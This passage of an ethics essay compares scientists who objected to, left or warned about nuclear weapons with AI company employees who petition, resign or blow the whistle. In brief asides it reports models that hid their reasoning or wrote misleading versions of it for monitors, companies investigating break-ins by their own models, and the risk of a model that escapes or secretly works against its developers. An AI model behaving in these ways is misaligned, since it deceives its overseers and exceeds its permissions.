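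The members also thought the existing design might not work. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, which Oppenheimer later called "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. He meant that nobody could argue with it on technical grounds, but the moral objection also lost much of its support once the weapon looked feasible.

Unlike Franck's committee, these objectors got a hearing. The government had asked for their advice before the main work began, and a majority of the Commission agreed with them. But other scientists, including Teller and Lawrence, lobbied for the bomb, and military leaders feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. Truman approved the work on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in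 which one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

### What the wartime objectors lacked

By June 1945 the bomb was only weeks from completion, so the Chicago scientists had little work left to withhold. Some of them had worried early. Gest recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge were discussing the bomb's political implications well before the Trinity test. But refusing to work would have had far more effect in 1943 or 1944, when many of them still thought they were racing Germany.

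Secrecy confined the argument to people inside the project. The petitioners couldn't go to Congress or a newspaper. They also didn't know what American codebreakers had learned from Japanese diplomatic messages, so officials could dismiss them as uninformed. And they could reach Truman only through people who had already chosen another course. Compton at least forwarded the petition and the poll, although he disagreed with Franck's committee.

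In 1949 the advisers had good access and reasonable timing, but they lost because the president disagreed. Better procedures can get objectors a hearing but can't ensure that anyone takes their advice.

### Petitions and refusals at Google

Employees of technology companies have an advantage over the petitioners of 1945 because rival companies compete to hire them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. In the same year nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for secret military work, and managers postponed it. Refusing a task can work well when the product depends on it and few people have the skills to do it.

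These victories did not last. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it signed a Pentagon deal that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) says, citing other reports, that Turner got more than 250 employees to sign a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. Google kept the deal, but says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner, who resigned in July, says those commitments aren't binding. His petition had far fewer signatures than the 2018 letter, and Google's main rivals now had military contracts too, so refusing one would have cost the company more.

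### Taking a concern outside the company

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Even mentioning the agreement could violate it. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken anyone's vested shares. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the terms.

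On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them William Saunders, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal conduct, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
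- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
- to support open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

California has since written part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.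 But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who builds a model and notices the same danger, but has no such duties, has to rely on weaker general laws.

Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. Workers may go straight to a regulator, and may go public if the regulator fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. British law has long protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend similar protection nationwide and stop companies from making employees waive it.

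A dispute at OpenAI shows how much these laws leave unsettled. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But California's act protects reports to officials and managers, and does not mention independent evaluators such as METR, with whom Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

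In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month can get someone fired today, everyone has to guess what is allowed. That could do harm even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining employees can't see those grounds. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as a warning about self-regulation.

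Outside evaluators working within OpenAI could give employees another way to raise objections, but the company keeps some control over what they can publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of four groups that OpenAI admitted in November. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a real safeguard.

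### Models that staff think too dangerous to release

The largest internal dispute so far became public on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to stop training new models entirely, and several feared that executives would put profits first.

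The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no number, only "many," so readers can't infer from it what a typical employee thinks. Anthropic's spokesperson did not dismiss the concern, saying the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage and pointing to a delay in pretraining a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would do little about a model that escapes or secretly works against its developers. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would also leave employees as almost the only people able to notice a danger, much as secrecy did in Chicago. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg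 Casar, who said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Sworn testimony to Congress would let legislators question them, which anonymous quotations don't allow.

### The case for making trouble

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address catastrophic risks, argued in November that AI companies need much more pressure from both employees and outsiders. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and executives fear losing staff or struggling to recruit if people conclude that the companies are "the bad guys." He adds that pressure can work within days, whereas legislation may come too late.

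One of Wiblin's own examples had a mixed result. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the commerce secretary could seek an order to halt dangerous training, and only from a single court in Washington. After fierce criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. But when Wiblin wrote, it had not addressed his main complaint, which was that states could not halt training themselves. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting.

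OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements is better evidence, as is Project Maven. In both cases the company could give way without abandoning its main business, and the public could see whether it had. It is much harder to show that employees have changed how fast a company trains its models. Fortune (2026) attributes last summer's training pauses partly to employees' concerns, but the companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models and might have paused anyway. The gains can also be temporary. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) summarises Wiblin's complaints about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a bad bill, dubious firings and "fresh clauses gagging staff", two years after OpenAI gave up its own such clauses.

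### Whether it is enough to have objected

A duty to object should require more than writing a memo that nobody reads, but it would be unfair to require people to make a president or chief executive listen, since nobody can force that. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George proposed that an engineer may go public about a serious danger once she has told her superiors and exhausted the channels inside the company. Under his rule, she is obliged to go public only if she also has documented evidence and good reason to believe that doing so will bring about the necessary change.

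De George's last condition protects people from ruining their careers for nothing. But it means that a company can release its employees from the duty by ignoring all of them. When the risk is human extinction, an objection with a one in a thousand chance of cutting that risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would still save 8,000 lives in expectation.

A fairer test is whether the objector acted like someone who wanted to change the decision. A nurse who notices a tenfold overdose telephones the doctor rather than only writing a note in the chart, and if he doesn't answer, she finds another one. Szilárd passes this test, since he tried Byrnes, the Franck Report and the petition in turn. So does a junior chemist who signed the petition in July 1945 and had no other way to reach anyone. To pass, an AI researcher with a specific fear about a model would have to raise it with someone who has authority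 to change the company's plans, while there is still time to change them, and take it further if no answer comes.

Managers who relay objections have a duty too. Even when they think an objection is wrong, they should pass it on promptly and unaltered, with their disagreement attached, and make sure the objector gets an answer. Compton did part of this. Groves held the petition until August, which removed whatever chance it had of reaching Truman in time.

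## Staying in the project or leaving it

A person whose objections have failed must decide whether to continue the work. Nearly everyone at Los Alamos stayed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come from Liverpool with the British team, left before the laboratory finished the bomb. He later wrote about his reasons for leaving and the others' reasons for staying.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Germany. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (quoted in Miller 2005), he says he had convinced himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use it, even against Germany. If Germany turned out to have no bomb, his reason for joining would no longer hold.

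Rotblat had his first shock in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls the remark in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the essay. The Soviets were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day. The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Late in 1944, at about the time of the Alsos mission's discovery in Strasbourg, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he asked to go home.

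The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove its accounts of conversations, but he had broken a security rule by visiting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

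The project could manage without one physicist. The ban on explaining why he left probably mattered more than his departure, because colleagues who shared his reasons never learned that someone had acted on them.

Rotblat took longer to leave than the usual story suggests. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he could see from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, but he stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. He left nine months after Groves's remark. That was a reasonable time to wait while Germany's progress was in doubt, but anyone who wants to stay can keep postponing the decision by asking for a little more certainty.

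Rotblat's colleagues most often said they stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others wanted to put off the debate until peace, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat did, but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

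Only the hope of saving lives was a good reason to continue. Curiosity explains why someone stays but doesn't justify it. Waiting for the test also cost the physicists leverage, because the army needed them much less once the design worked. It destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Fear for a career deserves some sympathy, especially in a junior person, but losing a career is a small harm compared with the destruction of a city. Rotblat was writing forty years later and had reason to remember his own choice kindly. He didn't claim to be better than the others, though, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in another such war.

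### Oppenheimer and Bethe look back

Oppenheimer ran the laboratory until the war was over. In his 1947 lecture, he said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". Time reported this as a frank admission of guilt, but he hadn't said what the sin was. Years later he explained that he had meant the physicists' pride in thinking they knew what was good for mankind, not the deaths the bomb had caused. "The physicists" also included Rotblat, and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission and refused to work on a bomb. It is easy to confess on behalf of a whole profession, and a young physicist can't learn from such a confession what anyone should have done differently.

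Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In 1950 he campaigned publicly against the hydrogen bomb, but then he helped to build it. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that by being at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, he testified that he still felt he had done the wrong thing.

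Bethe did become influential in disarmament, advising presidents and arguing for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. People who stay in a project to have influence can fairly cite him, although he was famous before he worked on the hydrogen bomb and might have had the same influence without it. In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, he called on scientists in all countries to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons. He was 89 by then and risked little by making the appeal. It would have been harder to make in 1951, when he was doing that work himself.

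### Resignations from AI companies

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to keep much more capable future AI under human control. He left in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI in April. He said in a statement that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly" (New York Post, June 2024). He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70 percent.

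Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards until February 2026. He warned in his farewell letter that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He came closest when he remarked on how hard it is to let values govern actions. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July over the Pentagon deal that he had petitioned against.

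What these people did next depended on what they objected to. Leike thought OpenAI in particular was failing, so he took his research to Anthropic, according to HuffPost's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Jacob Coxon also went from OpenAI to Anthropic, because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He came to think that the race itself was the problem and that changing employers couldn't solve it. In September 2026, after four months, he said he was leaving the industry.

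Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was worried about what it would do next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Some critics complained that he had exposed no wrongdoing. That affects how much the public learned from him, but not whether he was right to leave, since a person can refuse to take part in a risky project without showing that anyone else in it has done wrong.

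In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, observes that they had known about the dangers when they joined, and that some had joined because of them. They had since lost trust in the companies. Coxon told the magazine that he made up his mind after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. Some of those involved no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time.

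Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, which he has also left. He said that OpenAI plays down the most extreme risks because the benefits will be so large, while Anthropic stresses the risks and casts its competitors as villains. Both then conclude that they should build more powerful AI. Kokotajlo called this kind of reasoning "moral debt": a company gathers power now by doing what it admits is dangerous, and promises to use the power for good later. But the company can put off keeping that promise for as long as it has a competitor.

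Eight people who left are a skewed sample. Many of their former colleagues heard the same plans and stayed, some for good reasons.

### The case for staying

A safety researcher at an AI company has the best case for staying. The company will train its next model whether or not she is there. Some dangers appear first in the strongest models, months before anyone outside the company can use them. To study those dangers, she may need to read a model's private reasoning, change how it is trained and compare the results, none of which a customer can do. If she finds a remedy, she can take it to the people who run the training.

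*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that the company has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". That could be a reason to stay, since the problem still needs people to work on it, or a sign that staying isn't working. His candour is worth something in itself, because the current head of alignment science is harder to dismiss than a former employee.

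The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide how Claude should behave. In the essay announcing the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he didn't claim the company was immune to competitive pressure. He was right that taking such a job doesn't require optimism about the employer. A person may wish that nobody were building superintelligence and still think that, while companies are building it, somebody competent should work on its character.

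NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. Ten days later he told AFP that there was no longer enough time for that, and that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

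The argument about access is weaker than it was a year ago. METR and Redwood Research found flaws inside OpenAI without being on its staff, and more outside evaluators have since gained access. But they still depend on what the company will show them, and only employees can make most of the fixes.

### The case against staying

A company with respected safety researchers finds it easier to recruit, reassure customers and persuade governments to leave it alone. Anthropic's reputation for safety drew Coxon there, for example, and he went to work on pretraining, which makes models more powerful. Because he came from a rival, his move affected the whole field less than it affected Anthropic, but it shows that a reputation for safety can attract people who speed up the race.

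Safety research can also become part of the product. In 2017 Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. They meant this as a step towards safe AI, and companies later used the method to turn language models into assistants that millions of people would pay for.

It is also unclear how much anyone inside can change. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October 2026 and called for AI companies to be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). 不懂经 says he had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve model releases. He complained that he and his colleagues rushed from one release to the next and had little time even to think about fundamental change. Kokotajlo found OpenAI's leaders very good at listening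 to people, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. When employees raised concerns about OpenAI's military contracts, Sam Altman told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

An employee is also a poor judge of her own influence, because she has so much at stake in the answer. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some may plan to give a lot to charity. That would make them less greedy but not neutral, since someone who plans to spend her shares on malaria nets still has a reason to want the price to rise. Friends and status matter too. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying at a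 laboratory was partly a way of coping with powerlessness, because a person who watches the next model being trained feels a little safer.

Safety researchers should therefore distrust their own reasons for staying and ask people with no shares in the company to check them, though none of this proves that they should leave. Capability researchers are in a worse position because their own work adds to the danger. Pay and friendships give them a motive to stay too, but they can't justify staying by arguing that somebody has to make the models safe.

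### Decisions for three kinds of employee

Suppose three employees of one company all think AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The company will carry on without them, and any benefit of getting AI slightly sooner is too small to change the answer. The figures below are invented, and they count lives only where a substitute would have acted differently than the employee.

If a capability researcher's work adds one in 100,000 to the chance of extinction each year, and a substitute would have added 80 percent of that, her staying causes 16,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. She hopes to make up for this through her influence on the project. If she has a 1 percent chance each year of getting a precaution adopted that cuts the risk by one in 10,000, she saves 8,000 expected lives a year. She should leave or move to safety work unless she has evidence that her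 influence is much greater. Even if the two figures were equal, she would be imposing a risk on people who never accepted it, based on her own opinion of her importance.

Suppose a safety researcher's work at a company lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. A substitute would have achieved half of that, so she saves 40,000 expected lives a year. Her presence also helps the company sell and recruit, which adds two in a million to the risk, or 16,000 expected deaths a year, so on balance she saves 24,000 lives. At an outside evaluator with poorer access, she would save 40 percent as many as her work at the company does, or 16,000, without helping the company sell. She should stay unless outsiders' access improves enough to raise that figure above 60 percent.

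A payroll clerk's work adds one in ten million to the risk of catastrophe, and a substitute would have done 99.9 percent of that work. Her staying causes less than one expected death, and if she has rent to pay, it would be harsh to tell her to quit. But a support job can add more danger than its title suggests. A recruiter who brings in a capability researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field has added roughly as much danger as the researcher.

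The safety researcher's answer is the most likely of the three to change, because it depends on how good access is outside the company, which varies over time. She therefore has to reconsider her decision from time to time, which people in comfortable jobs rarely do unless something forces them to.

### Exit conditions

An exit condition is an advance statement of what would lead a person to leave a project. Rotblat in effect had one, because he joined for a single purpose and could tell when it no longer applied. Many of his colleagues joined for the same purpose without setting an exit condition, and they found new reasons to stay when they needed them.

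A useful condition for leaving specifies a date and something the employee could observe. "I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety" is too vague to ever be clearly met. "I'll leave if we start training a model to do most of our research before outside evaluators have tested our controls" is much better. The employee should give a copy to someone outside the company who will ask about it. If Hubinger has such a condition, publishing it would help the rest of us judge how much we can infer about Anthropic from his staying.

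Staying has probably become an excuse when an employee:

- has never written her conditions down, or has shown them to nobody
- has seen a condition met and replaced it with a new one
- can't name a decision that went differently because she was there
- counts a manager's sympathy as influence
- always means to leave after the next launch, or the next batch of shares
- has drifted from safety research into product work and still gives the old explanation.

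Researchers can also use such a condition together, instead of each leaving alone. In the resignation thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces, Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different terms. A company would find it much harder to ignore fifty researchers who had signed the same condition than one who threatened to quit, particularly if the fifty were the people who knew how to run its largest training jobs.

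### What a person still owes after leaving

Leaving a project stops a builder from adding to the danger but doesn't undo what she has already added. OpenAI can still use whatever Coxon improved in his three years of pretraining research there. He is like a driver whose lorry has spilled oil on the road, who remains responsible for the spill even if he gives up driving.

When a scientist leaves a company, how much blame he deserves for his work there depends on what he knew when he did it. Changing his mind later doesn't remove that blame, although leaving early, at some personal sacrifice, counts in his favour. His responsibility for what the company does next should shrink as other people make new choices that he couldn't have foreseen. But if the company does just what he warned it would do, using methods he supplied, he is still partly responsible for the result.

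The first duty of someone leaving a project is to hand over essential work. A safety researcher who is the only person able to run a monitoring system shouldn't leave until someone else can run it, unless the company uses the handover to keep her indefinitely. After that, she owes some effort to reduce the danger she helped to create, in proportion to her part in it and to what she can still do. Rotblat moved into medical physics so that he could decide how people applied his work, and he spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He did more than anyone could demand of a man who had spent less than a year at Los Alamos.

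Former employees should also try not to profit from what they condemn. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he had kept them. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money", and said that he liked money and would give the shares away if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

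His first answer was partly right, because OpenAI loses nothing when a former employee gives away his shares. But the money could pay for research or campaigning that reduces the danger, and he would no longer keep a reward for having increased it. Even with the pledge, he has an interest in OpenAI's value, because his chosen causes will get more if it rises before he sells. He has not said which organisations will receive the money.

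## Warning governments and the public

People who leave a project can still tell others what they know about it, and so can many who stay. Builders have a duty to warn because other people can't judge a danger they don't know about. If a chemist discovers that her factory is leaking an odourless poison into a river, the families who drink the water depend on her to tell them. They may have sensible views about how much pollution to accept in return for jobs, but they can't apply those views to a leak they have never heard of.

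Outsiders depend on AI companies for accurate accounts of their models' failures. In July 2026, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models more as operational failures than as alignment failures. According to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the company found a fourth break-in and in September put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Very few people outside the company could have corrected the first account.

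A scientist or technologist can warn a government privately, which makes sense when publicity would help an attacker. But officials may respond by developing the technology themselves, as American officials did after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, or they may prefer to keep the public calm.

### The campaign of 1945 and 1946

Secrecy had stopped the Manhattan Project's scientists from speaking in public before Hiroshima. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy, with heavy penalties for breaches of security. Scientists from the project's laboratories went to Washington to lobby against it and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. In December a group in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One of its founders, Eugene Rabinowitch, had helped write the Franck Report.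 Bohr, Einstein and Oppenheimer contributed to a book of essays, *One World or None*, which sold 100,000 copies in 1946.

The campaign succeeded in the United States in August 1946, when Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The scientists can't take all the credit, because they had allies in the Senate and the White House. The law also imposed strict secrecy, and the commission went on to build thousands of bombs.

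American scientists failed to get international control of atomic energy. A report that Oppenheimer largely shaped proposed an international agency to own uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a revised version that included penalties no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and the talks soon stalled. The scientists could pressure Congress because its members had to win elections, but they had no similar way to pressure Stalin and almost no way to talk to Soviet physicists.

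### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that went wrong, brought scientists back into public debate. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how researchers challenged official claims that fallout posed little danger to health. On 23 December 1954 Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a nuclear war would do. The response encouraged him to draft a statement for a few eminent scientists of different nationalities and politics to sign. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* explains that he worded it to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Einstein signed shortly before his death in April 1955, and Russell presented the statement to reporters in London on 9 July.

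Nine of the eleven signatories had already won Nobel prizes, and Rotblat would win one later. Leopold Infeld, in Poland, was the only one working in a communist country. The signatories included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused Szilárd's request for secrecy in 1939, and Percy Bridgman, who had argued in 1947 that scientists should not have to answer for the uses of their work. Bridgman may have seen no conflict in volunteering for a responsibility that he thought nobody should demand of scientists.

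*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned that fallout could spread much further than anyone had supposed, and that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It said that experts considered the worst outcome possible, though none called it certain. It also argued that nations had to give up war itself, because both sides would start making the bombs again as soon as war broke out, even if they had been banned. The signatories would still welcome a ban, but only as a first step, because it might reduce tension and the fear of surprise attack.

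The Russell-Einstein Manifesto says its signatories were speaking "as human beings", not as members of any nation or creed. This allowed a communist and an anti-communist to sign it together. But the manifesto also relied on their standing. Einstein's name increased its immediate impact, as McMaster University notes, and the text appealed to expertise by reporting that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

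I don't think it is dishonest to use both kinds of standing, provided that readers can tell which one each claim rests on. The Manifesto's footnotes help readers do this. In them, Joliot-Curie and the geneticist Hermann Muller added three reservations between them, about renouncing war, limiting national sovereignty and reducing armaments. All three concern politics, and nobody recorded a reservation about the physics. The Manifesto is weakest where the signatories said they had not found that experts' views on the danger depended "in any degree upon their politics or prejudices". They cited no survey, and some of the scientists Russell invited had declined to sign.

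### The Göttingen Eighteen

Two years later, eighteen West German nuclear scientists combined a warning with a refusal. The government was considering tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons for its new army. Some of the scientists had privately tried and failed to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß. On 5 April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly played down the weapons. The physicists, led by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, published their reply a week later, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*.

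The signatories explained that "tactical" described a weapon's target, not its size, and that each tactical bomb was about as destructive as the one that hit Hiroshima. They knew of no way to protect a large population from hydrogen bombs. According to the translation in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they offered no policy for the great powers and granted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, though they doubted it would do so forever. They recommended that a small country like their own give up nuclear weapons of every kind. They also declared that none of them would take part "in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", in the wording given by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science.

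A refusal makes a warning more believable, because people who mean what they say usually act on it. But the Eighteen gave up little by refusing, since West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons and nobody was asking them to build any. Several of them, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, had worked on the wartime uranium project. The historian Horst Kant (2002) writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that they could hardly have missed its military interest. Lorenz (2011) concludes in *Protest of the physicists* that moral responsibility was only one of their motives, alongside the interests of their science, and that signing made them prominent.

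Adenauer won that September's election easily. But the declaration helped start a mass movement against nuclear arms the next year, and West Germany never acquired its own warheads.

In a 1960 essay, *The Social Responsibilities of Scientists*, Russell argued that a scientist can't honestly say that his business is only to provide knowledge. He conceded that even a large body of scientists could not prevent all misuse, but thought they could reduce it by informing the public and pressing for research whose uses are mostly good. A single announcement would not fulfil this duty. Scientists would have to keep explaining the dangers, because the public forgets and governments issue reassurances.

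### How Pugwash worked

The Manifesto had called on scientists to meet. In July 1957, twenty-two of them from ten countries gathered in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven were American and three were Soviet. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The scientists divided into groups on radiation, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists, and set up a committee to organise more meetings.

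Participants came as individuals, not as government representatives, and mostly spoke off the record. A Soviet physicist could explore an idea without committing Moscow to it, and an American could find out which objections were serious. Both could then report to officials at home. Rotblat, secretary general from 1959 to 1973, ran the organisation with very little money, by his own account. The organisers soon stopped taking money from Eaton because Americans had come to regard his campaigning as pro-Soviet.

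Pugwash participants were less independent than the rules implied. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Beijing controlled the Chinese delegation, while some American participants kept in close touch with the White House. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade certain official advisers to hold separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. Some closeness to government was necessary, because private conversations would have achieved little if nobody in power heard about them. But it also meant that each side had to wonder whether a colleague was giving his own opinion or his government's.

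Privacy also limited the reach of the Pugwash conferences, which mainly informed people who already had influence, whereas the Manifesto's signatories had tried to alarm everyone. When Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, few members of the public had heard of either.

### How much influence Pugwash had

Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) reports a common view that the conferences laid the foundations for several arms treaties. The evidence is much stronger for some of these treaties than for others.

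The evidence that scientists' warnings influenced governments is best for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would build more of them to get through. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences could more easily stop the missiles that the other side had left. Many Soviet scientists at first saw nothing wrong with defending a city. The Americans argued their case at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings that grew out of them, and the head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, seems to have become more sympathetic during 1964. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, finds that these contacts contributed greatly to changing the Soviet position.

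Yet the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending missile defences to President Johnson in June 1967. Their cost and poor performance also gave both governments reasons to abandon them. The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders understand an American proposal that they might otherwise have taken for a trick, but it is harder to show that there would have been no treaty without the scientists' work.

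McMaster University credits Pugwash with a crucial role in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground tests, and in December Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea. But the treaty left underground tests legal, so it didn't require the instruments. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout probably mattered more, though scientists had done a lot to make the public aware of the danger.

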